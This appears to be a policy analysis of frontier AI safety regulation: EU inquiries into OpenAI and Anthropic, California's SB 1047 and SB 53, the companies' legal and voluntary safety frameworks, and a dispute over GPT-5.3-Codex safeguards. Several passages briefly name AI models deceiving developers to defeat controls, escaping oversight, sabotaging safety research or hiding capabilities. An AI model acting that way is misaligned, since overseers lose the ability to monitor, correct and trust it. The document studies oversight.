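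Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in November that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on the 6th. She said an investigation could follow, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), so it may be too strong to say that the Commission was already investigating the companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

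Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, partly because the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. This is a problem for the Code's whole design, which relies on companies to find out what their models do and tell the regulator. The reporting deadline starts only when a company becomes aware of an incident, so it does not cover incidents the company has missed.

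The incidents also exposed a dispute over whether the Act covers testing. Lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that a research exemption puts testing outside it. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also say that current rules do not cover the research, testing or development phase. The Commission rejects this. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affected the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans*.

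The wording of Article 55 partly supports the Commission, because it covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. This does not settle the question, though, because an activity that is exempt from the Act is also exempt from Article 55. The Code is clearer, because its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, recognised that they should manage risk throughout a model's life, including before release. But the Code is voluntary, and the Commission's fines are for breaches of the Act. If the critics are right about the exemption, no European regulator can hold the companies to this commitment for the period before release.

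The AI Office's capacity is also limited. The drafters of the safety chapter had asked for 100 people in its safety unit and 200 in total to implement the Act. The Commission added 38 staff when enforcement began, and The New Indian Express reported that the whole office had around 125. According to the same report, the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of American export control orders, and an EU official conceded that this could happen again. Such controls can weaken the EU's legal right of access to models developed abroad.

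In November, three civil society organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, wrote to EU leaders about these weaknesses. According to Uuk's summary of the letter, they urged the Commission to follow its requests for information with the stronger measures available to it, such as testing models itself, imposing fines and removing models from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, starting with how much computing power a company used and how its models scored in tests.

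## California's move from SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature has passed two bills on frontier AI safety, both by state senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. Both bills require a developer to write its own safety document. SB 1047 would have let a court find that document inadequate, whereas under SB 53 the developer mainly has to publish it and follow it.

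### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and to some expensive modified versions of them. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes that a model committed with little human supervision, as well as other harms of comparable gravity.

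SB 1047's central duty was reasonable care, the ordinary standard of negligence law, under which people must take the precautions a reasonable person would take in their position. Before training a model, the developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the tests for dangerous capabilities, the conditions for a shutdown, and protections that would amount to reasonable care if carried out. It also had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer would publish a redacted copy, and the state's Attorney General could demand the full text.

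Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and keep records that would let others repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the bill prohibited the developer from releasing the model or using it for anything except training it, evaluating it or complying with the law.

SB 1047 would have required an independent auditor to examine every developer's compliance each year from 2026. An earlier proposal, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, would have started the audits in 2028. SB 1047 would also have required a senior officer to sign an annual statement of compliance and the developer to report a safety incident within 72 hours.

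Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have sued for damages or for a court order to stop a violation. If a violation caused injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the court could also have imposed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a newly trained model costing more than $100 million, the 10% limit would have exceeded $10 million.

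SB 1047 still gave company practice a role in setting the standard. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how it compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models. These considerations were "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer could not have escaped liability simply by matching its competitors.

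The bill would also have created a Board of Frontier Models, whose nine members could have no financial interest in a regulated company. From 2027, the board would have approved both state guidance on preventing unreasonable risks and annual updates to the computing threshold.

### The veto and the California Report

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to how the bill selected the models it regulated. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill imposed stringent standards on even the basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wrote that regulation should be based on evidence about how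 AI capabilities were developing and should keep pace with the technology.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before regulating AI, and thought a California-only law might be justified if Congress did nothing.

SB 53 kept the flaws that Newsom had identified in SB 1047. It has the same computing threshold of 10^26 operations, and it reserves its main duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A well-funded start-up that SB 1047 would have covered can therefore escape most of SB 53. The duties also do not depend on how customers use a model. Newsom could accept a crude boundary without contradicting himself because SB 53 demanded much less of the companies it covered, but in that case the lighter duties explain his signature better than any improvement in the bill's scope.

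After the veto, Newsom asked three experts to advise the state: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The resulting study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), took no position on any particular bill. Its guiding principle was "trust but verify". It argued that the state should draw on the companies' expertise and require them to publish information about their systems according to clear standards that policymakers develop. The state should also ensure that others can check the companies' safety claims, through independent evaluations, protection for whistleblowers and reports of harm after release.

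Because the science of testing AI models was immature, Bommasani and colleagues recommended what they called evidence-generating policy, meaning rules that would produce the information needed to write better rules later. They drew one of their historical lessons from tobacco companies that had hidden their knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a July analysis of Wiener's second bill.

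### What legislators removed from SB 53

The July version of SB 53 was already much lighter than SB 1047. It had no duty of reasonable care and no ban on dangerous releases. It required developers to describe their safety measures "in specific detail" and publish their risk assessments for models they used internally. If releasing a model would pose a catastrophic risk, the developer had to explain its decision to release the model anyway.

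The committee then proposed annual independent audits, starting in 2030 to give the AI auditing industry time to grow. The auditors would have checked whether each developer complied with its own protocol, but not whether the protocol was good enough.

The audits did not survive the summer. The committee's second analysis, *SB 53* (2025), prepared for a hearing on 11 September, says that legislators had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. Among other changes, they:

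- removed the independent audits;
- reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million;
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, which left outside testers and auditors without them;
- replaced publication of internal-use risk assessments with confidential summaries;
- took away the Attorney General's power to update the bill's coverage by regulation.

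Legislators also changed the bill's definitions. The July version included assisting in a cyberattack among the dangerous capabilities. The final text covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight, so it may not cover a model that helps a criminal gang run its own attack. Another change widened the bill by lowering the threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

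The Senate had passed an earlier version by 37 votes to none. The Senate accepted the amended bill by 29 to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom presented the bill as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

### What SB 53 requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) acknowledges that it builds on company practice. The Legislature found that the major developers had already voluntarily made safety frameworks "an industry best practice," but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

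The statute applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations in total, including any the developer later uses to modify the model. The committee's September analysis mistakenly calls this figure a rate per second in one passage. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties.

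SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, and crimes such as murder and theft that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and help with a weapon counts only if it is expert-level. The statute excludes risks from information already public in much the same form and from lawful federal government activity.

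A large frontier developer's published framework must describe how the developer approaches:

1. incorporating national and international standards and industry best practices;
2. defining and assessing the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying safeguards based on those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
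5. using outsiders to assess risks and safeguards;
6. updating the framework;
7. securing unreleased model weights;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure that staff carry out these procedures;
10. managing risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight.

The later disputes over OpenAI's conduct centre on the duty to comply with the framework. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

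When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially changed model, it must publish a transparency report. Smaller companies need to report only basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It may include all of this in the model card it publishes anyway.

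Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public learns less about a model when only the company is using it than after its release.

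All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reportable incidents are:

- theft of or tampering with model weights that results in death or injury;
- loss of control that causes death or injury;
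- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- deception by a model to defeat its developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

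The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not stop these employees from reporting, or punish them for reporting, a violation of the statute or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The rules cover reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

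Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The penalty clause names only large frontier developers, so it sets no fine for smaller ones that break their duties to report incidents and avoid false statements.

### The two bills compared

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
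|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those with models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs, and some modified versions | Those with models above 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety document | Protocol whose protections must amount to reasonable care | Framework that describes the developer's own thresholds and safeguards |
| Duty to follow the document | Yes | Yes |
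| Release of a dangerous model | Prohibited if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No prohibition |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Whistleblowers protected | Employees, and contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks | Employees who work on critical safety risks |
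| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, if a violation causes harm or imminent danger | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| Other remedies | Injunctions and damages | None specified for breaches of the framework |
| New supervisory body | Board of Frontier Models | None |

### A developer with a very lenient threshold

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue has trained a model above the computing threshold. Under its framework, a model is dangerous in biology only if it enables at least 90% of novices in a trial to complete every step of making a known pathogen, using harmless substitutes. In the trial, 40% succeed. The framework therefore requires no additional safeguards, and the developer releases the model.

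Under SB 53, the developer has probably complied, because it defined a threshold, tested the model against it and acted on the result. The Attorney General could argue that a 90% threshold does not identify capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk", and courts must interpret the statute liberally to achieve its purposes. But this argument looks weak, because the statute refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", and the committee's September analysis states that the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures.

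The developer's transparency report must summarise the results of its risk assessments, so it has to disclose something about the trial. Journalists and rival companies might then notice how lenient the threshold was. However, the summary might state only that the model stayed below the threshold, and the developer can redact details to protect trade secrets or public safety. If the developer also announced that the model posed no catastrophic risk, the Attorney General could use the trial results to argue that the statement was misleading. The developer would reply that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

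SB 53 would also protect a biosecurity specialist on the developer's staff who reported the danger to the Attorney General, even though the company had broken no rule. Ordinary whistleblower laws often cover only reports of illegal conduct. But SB 53 gives the Attorney General no express power to stop the release.

A second developer has an equally capable model but a threshold of 10%. If it releases the model without the safeguards its framework requires, it violates SB 53 and faces a penalty of up to $1 million. The state can punish only the second developer, because it promised more, even though the two releases are equally dangerous. The second developer could have avoided the violation by raising its threshold to 90% before the release and publishing its reasons.

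Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have challenged the 90% threshold itself. The bill would have required the protocol's protections to amount to reasonable care, which would have been hard to argue if the developer ignored a 40% success rate. If other leading developers' protocols called for action at 10%, that would have counted against the developer. A court that found the remaining risk unreasonable could have blocked the release or ordered the developer to withdraw the model.

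SB 1047 would not have guaranteed this outcome. It set no numerical threshold for unreasonable risk, so the result would have depended on expert evidence and on the judge. If every leading developer had used a 90% threshold, comparison with them would have helped the defendant. The Attorney General might also have learned of the trial too late, because the first compliance statement was due up to 30 days after release. The published protocol, an auditor or a whistleblower could have given an earlier warning, but only if someone in the Attorney General's office acted on it.

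### Gathering evidence or leaving the standard to companies

The best defence of SB 53 is that nobody yet knows which thresholds are right. Bommasani and colleagues found no rigorous science of AI evaluation, and warned that early policy choices can shape a system long afterwards. A legislature that wrote a 10% or 90% threshold into law in 2025 would have been guessing. If companies have to disclose their own choices first, the legislature can compare them, learn from incidents and set a standard on better evidence.

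This is a good argument against putting a number in a statute, but SB 1047 did not set a number for dangerous capability either, and its standard of reasonable care could have become stricter as knowledge improved. A stronger objection to SB 1047 is that courts would have had to decide what was reasonable before experts agreed, and developers could not have been sure in advance that they were complying.

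SB 53 may also produce less evidence than its defenders hope. Its findings call for "standardized, and objective reporting", but it prescribes no common test or format, so two developers' results may not be comparable. Most incidents become reportable only after someone has been hurt. Developers don't have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights unless it results in death or injury. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

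Removing the audits is harder to defend on these grounds, because audits are a way to gather evidence. SB 53 kept some means of verification, including whistleblower protection and the ban on false statements. But Bommasani and colleagues had wanted robust mechanisms for checking safety claims independently. The statute lets each developer decide how far outsiders take part, so it follows the "trust" part of the principle more closely than the "verify" part.

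Critics can also point out that SB 53 lets the companies it regulates set the standard of safety. Its own findings support them, stating that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". SB 1047 would have made taking care a legal duty, but SB 53 mentions it only in the introductory findings, as something the legislature hopes companies will do.

In a letter reproduced in the committee's September analysis, Anthropic supported the bill and wrote that all covered models would be "legally held to this standard". That is true of the duty to publish and follow a framework, but each company still chooses the threshold in its framework. Anthropic also argued, more convincingly, that without a law developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. SB 53 prevents a large developer from abandoning its framework or risk summaries altogether,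 but not from weakening the framework.

The two assessments could be compatible if disclosure were a first stage and the legislature later used what it learned to set a minimum standard. SB 53 sets no date for a second stage. Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of covered models and developers, but that task does not include judging whether the companies' thresholds are strict enough.

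## Anthropic and OpenAI separate their legal documents from their voluntary policies

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to follow the framework it publishes, but the developer chooses which document serves as that framework. Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a new document for this and kept their older safety policies as voluntary ones.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail its plans for complying with the law. Anthropic said in its announcement that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and would describe what the company considers best practice, even where that exceeds or differs from the law.

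OpenAI published its own legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. The document is both the framework that SB 53 requires and the public summary of the Safety and Security Framework that OpenAI must write as a signatory of the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the new document applies the relevant parts of that framework to specific legal obligations.

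### How the documents differ

| | Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Compliance document for SB 53 and other rules | Voluntary | Compliance document for SB 53 and public summary for the EU Code | Voluntary |
| Risks covered | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control; harmful manipulation | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
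| Thresholds | Capability tiers | Capability thresholds, each with a company plan and a recommendation for the whole industry | Three tiers for each risk except manipulation, which has none | High and Critical |
| Commitment to stop | Anthropic's announcement mentions none | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors | No deployment while the remaining risk exceeds what OpenAI accepts | Halt to development at Critical until OpenAI has specified safeguards |
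| Who may amend | The company, which must publish material changes and its reasons within 30 days | Chief executive and safety officer propose; board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Senior staff propose; legal department oversees; board bodies review material changes | Safety Advisory Group proposes; leadership decides |

The legal documents cover more kinds of risk than the voluntary ones. Anthropic sets no threshold for cyberattacks in its voluntary policy and studies them separately, but it assesses them under its compliance framework. OpenAI's legal document adds manipulation, nuclear and radiological threats, and a broader category of loss of control.

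Where its legal document covers the same subjects as its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reused the framework's definitions. Tier 2 for biological and chemical threats closely follows the framework's High threshold, including the comparison with tools available in 2021, and Tier 3 follows the Critical threshold. California can therefore now enforce a document containing definitions that OpenAI wrote for its own use. The parts OpenAI added are less developed. OpenAI has no separate tiers for nuclear weapons, which it says nobody can fully study outside a classified setting, and it calls most of its tiers for loss of control "exploratory".

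OpenAI also had to adopt the statute's much lower threshold for severe harm, which is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. Its legal document leaves out serious injuries, which also count under SB 53, but it gives the figures as examples and may not exclude injuries.

OpenAI's legal document and its voluntary Preparedness Framework are each stricter in one respect about when to stop. Under the legal document, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level until it has reduced that risk, with no exception like the Preparedness Framework's for competition from less careful rivals. But only the Preparedness Framework expressly calls for a halt to development. The legal document allows development to continue when the risk is acceptable, and a lawyer could argue that this implies a halt when it is not. OpenAI decides what is acceptable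 through a "holistic judgment" of the evidence.

None of the four documents lets anyone outside the company's governance bodies vote on amendments. Anthropic's voluntary policy requires the company to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, which is stricter than SB 53's 30-day limit. OpenAI's legal document uses the 30-day limit. OpenAI's legal department determines which updates that document needs. Material changes go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for compliance in the EU.

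### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In its December announcement, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 ensured that developers' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" as models became more capable or competition intensified. Nine weeks later, Anthropic dropped the best-known commitment in its voluntary policy, which since 2023 had been not to train or deploy models unless it had adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective on 24 February, replaced that promise with a list of safeguards Anthropic plans to apply regardless of other companies and a separate list of what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

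Anthropic's recommendations for the industry differ greatly from its own plans for the most dangerous biological capabilities. If a model could significantly help a team of experts create a weapon far deadlier than COVID-19, Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing it. This would probably require protection against well-resourced attackers. Anthropic itself plans to cover more uses of the model with protections at least as strong as those it already had, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to such threats. The old pledge would have required the company to stop if it could not meet its recommendation for the industry. The new policy allows it to continue but requires it to discuss the gap in a public Risk Report.

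Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, when it has a clear lead and when all its competitors can make a strong case for safety. Both promises cover only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams. The first lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, and the second requires only that its protections be as good as its competitors'. Neither applies if a careless competitor is close behind, a situation Anthropic considers likely enough to prepare for and the one in which the public would have most reason to want a binding promise from somebody.

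Anthropic later softened the impression that it would never pause otherwise. In version 3.1, published in April, it stated that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. Anthropic described this as clarifying a freedom it already had, and the change created no new duty. In the July text, the company promises that it "would strongly consider" pausing.

### The reasons and the objections

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Second, governments had moved slowly and now put competitiveness and growth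 ahead of safety. Third, it might be impossible for any company to build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

The first reason does little to justify dropping the pledge. When Anthropic could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution, and it could have kept doing so. The ambiguity did make it harder for Anthropic to persuade other companies and governments to act, which had been one of the policy's aims.

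The other two reasons better support Anthropic's argument that a careful developer should not stop alone, because it would leave the field to careless developers and lose its ability to do safety research. Dropping the pledge openly was more honest than keeping it in name by defining future safeguards so loosely that they were easy to achieve, which Anthropic said it could have done.

A critic can reply that the old pledge was valuable because it did not depend on competitors. A promise to stop is needed only when stopping has a downside. If each developer makes its restraint conditional on everyone else's, all of them can continue while each correctly points out that the others have not stopped. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it endorsed SB 53 as a way to stop rivals from rolling back safety commitments, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. The critic's argument shows that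 Anthropic gave up a commitment that might have put pressure on competitors, but it does not show that a pause by Anthropic would have led any of them to pause.

Anthropic added obligations in the same rewrite. It must publish Risk Reports every three to six months, explain why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks, and set safety goals publicly and grade itself against them. If a decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report. If Anthropic significantly redacts the public version of a report that covers a highly capable model, an outside expert must review the report. These measures make a bad decision easier to see, but the outside reviewer can only publish an opinion and cannot stop the company.

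### Did SB 53 apply to the change?

SB 53 almost certainly did not restrict Anthropic's decision. The law requires the company to follow its Frontier Compliance Framework and to explain material changes to it. The pledge was in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic had expressly kept voluntary.

The result would have been much the same if Anthropic had used its voluntary policy as its statutory framework. Anthropic published the new version and its reasons on the day the change took effect, well within the statute's deadline, and SB 53 does not prevent a developer from weakening its framework. At most, Anthropic would have had to keep the pledge until it completed the revision.

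SB 53's ban on misleading statements offers narrower protection, but it also covers statements outside the statutory framework. The Attorney General might have had a case if Anthropic had kept advertising the pledge while secretly ignoring it, but openly withdrawing a promise doesn't mislead anyone.

Anthropic's December statement was therefore accurate but narrower than it sounded. It described commitments to transparency practices, such as publishing a framework and reporting on new models, and the company kept those practices in February. SB 53 makes it harder for a developer to abandon them quietly, but doesn't prevent it from publicly abandoning a promise to stop.

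Anthropic has continued to revise the policy, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) was the fourth update in under five months. Some of the changes strengthened outside checks. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an external review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. Another change reduced access to unredacted Risk Reports. Anthropic had promised to share them with all staff who hold its regular clearance, but since July it has guaranteed only that at least 200 employees will receive them.

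Anthropic also revised the threshold for automated research, which determines when a model counts as "highly capable" and the promises to delay can apply. Suppose AI tools make research twice as fast as it would otherwise be, but a chip shortage offsets the gain and the overall pace of progress stays constant. In July Anthropic decided that this would not count as the "dramatic acceleration" that crosses the threshold, because the trend might just continue. A model could still cross the threshold by replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The reasoning is defensible, since Anthropic wants to detect runaway progress, but revising the threshold lets the company change when its promise to delay applies without rewording the promise.

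### Manipulation leaves one document and enters another

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 but then signed the EU Code, which requires signatories to address the risk of harmful manipulation. Its 2026 legal document therefore covers the use of models for influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion. OpenAI wrote the document partly to comply with the Code, so there is good evidence that the Code influenced it, whereas in many of the earlier comparisons the direction of influence is unclear.

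The Code had less effect on what OpenAI does about manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and sets no tiers for this risk, although the passage refers to "this risk tier". It estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three categories, but says it is in the early stages of developing an approach to manipulation. It argues that monitoring models after release is often a better response to this risk than testing them beforehand.

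This argument has some merit, because an influence campaign depends on who runs it, how many accounts they control and whom they target, and a laboratory test can reproduce little of that. But monitoring starts after the public has access to the model, and it can detect a campaign only once it has begun. A tier would also commit OpenAI in advance to stronger safeguards at a stated level of capability, and without one nobody can show that the company has passed a threshold it set for itself.

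The omission also fits poorly with the Code, which requires capability tiers and a risk estimate for manipulation, as it does for the other compulsory risks. The public document is only a summary, so the version OpenAI must give the AI Office could contain more, though OpenAI's statement that it is still developing an approach makes that less likely. California can do little about the gap because manipulation is not among the catastrophic risks SB 53 lists.

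Anthropic's documents are similarly divided. The December announcement of its compliance framework did not mention manipulation, but by July 2026 Anthropic had included it among the risks it assesses under the framework. The voluntary policy still has no threshold for manipulation.

Google, Microsoft and xAI also signed the Code's safety chapter, so they too have agreed to treat manipulation as a risk they must assess. Meta, which did not sign, must still assess systemic risks under the AI Act if it places a sufficiently powerful model on the EU market, but it has not accepted the Code's list of risks.

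### A legal minimum and revocable promises

Keeping separate legal and voluntary documents weakens a company's incentive to promise little, because the company can try stricter measures in its voluntary policy and abandon those that fail without breaking the law. Voluntary policies may become more ambitious as a result, and other developers and legislators can learn from them.

The drawback is that the law guarantees only a minimum, which the companies mostly write themselves. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state AI bills had failed while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Legislators can still add to that practice, as the EU did by including manipulation as a category, but a category has little force until somebody specifies what the company must do about it.

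The separation may also be less complete than the companies intend. Anthropic acknowledges that its voluntary policy may help meet some regulatory requirements, and OpenAI's legal document refers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company makes deployment decisions. A regulator could argue that a passage in a voluntary policy becomes part of the legal framework when the company relies on it in its legal document. If that argument succeeded, some voluntary commitments would become enforceable, but companies would also have a reason to remove the references.

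Anthropic proposes a different solution in its policy, which states that third parties should probably decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. In June 2026, the company proposed that governments require developers of the most capable models to test for catastrophic risks, engage external evaluators and disclose the results (Anthropic, 2026). Rules that applied to every leading developer would address its main objection to pausing alone. Until such rules exist, Anthropic's board, not the state, decides whether to restore the pledge to pause.

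## Disputes over whether OpenAI followed its own framework

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 less than six weeks after the law took effect. In July 2026, an incident prompted several experts to ask whether OpenAI's models had crossed the highest danger threshold in the company's framework. The Midas Project made further allegations in September, and California sued OpenAI in November, mostly over the July incident.

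### GPT-5.3-Codex and the "High" rating

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity at launch. A model counts as High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating an entire operation against a reasonably well-protected target.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes three tests: professional-level hacking puzzles, attacks on real flaws in web applications, and multi-step operations in a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three. OpenAI did not think this proved the model was High, partly because the simulated network had no defenders who might notice an attack. But OpenAI could not rule out that it was, so it applied the safeguards for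 High as a precaution.

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had left out some of those safeguards. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires special protections at this level against misalignment, meaning that the model itself deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The cybersecurity safeguards that OpenAI emphasised in its system card were meant to stop human attackers.

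OpenAI replied that the misalignment protections were necessary only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It had put this explanation in the system card. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, so it concluded that the requirement did not apply. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring the protections for a High cyber rating alone.

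OpenAI told Nolan that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said the system card was meant to clarify it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. He thought OpenAI was claiming ambiguity to avoid admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, the company still had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy, which it acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure. It relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy when one of the company's earlier, less advanced models already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

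OpenAI assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule it out, but it accepted indirect evidence that the model lacked autonomy, which it could not measure directly. In the same system card, OpenAI credited the model with "sustained, coherent progress across long horizons" on hacking puzzles. This does not refute OpenAI's conclusion, because working steadily on a long puzzle is not the same as operating alone for days. Still, OpenAI was less cautious about autonomy, and that half of its test decided whether it had to add the safeguards.

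### Clarifying a rule or changing it

SB 53 requires a developer to publish and explain a change to its framework within 30 days, but only if the change is "material", a term the statute does not define. A developer that only clarifies what its framework always meant has no such duty.

Whether OpenAI clarified or changed its framework depends on what the framework required before the release. If the safeguard already applied only to models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, OpenAI explained an existing rule. If a High cyber rating alone triggered it, OpenAI used the system card to remove that safeguard from the model the card described.

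The timing gives some reason for suspicion, because the explanation appeared with the model and justified releasing it as it was. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have resolved any uncertainty before the release. But OpenAI stated its interpretation publicly, where critics could find and challenge it within days, which is some evidence that it wasn't trying to hide a change.

Even if a court decided that OpenAI had changed the rule, the company could argue that it adopted the narrower version before the release and disclosed it in the system card, well within the 30-day deadline. The state could answer that SB 53 requires a revised framework, not just a passage in a report about one model. If the state were right, OpenAI would have violated the duty to publish, which is much less serious than releasing a model without required safeguards.

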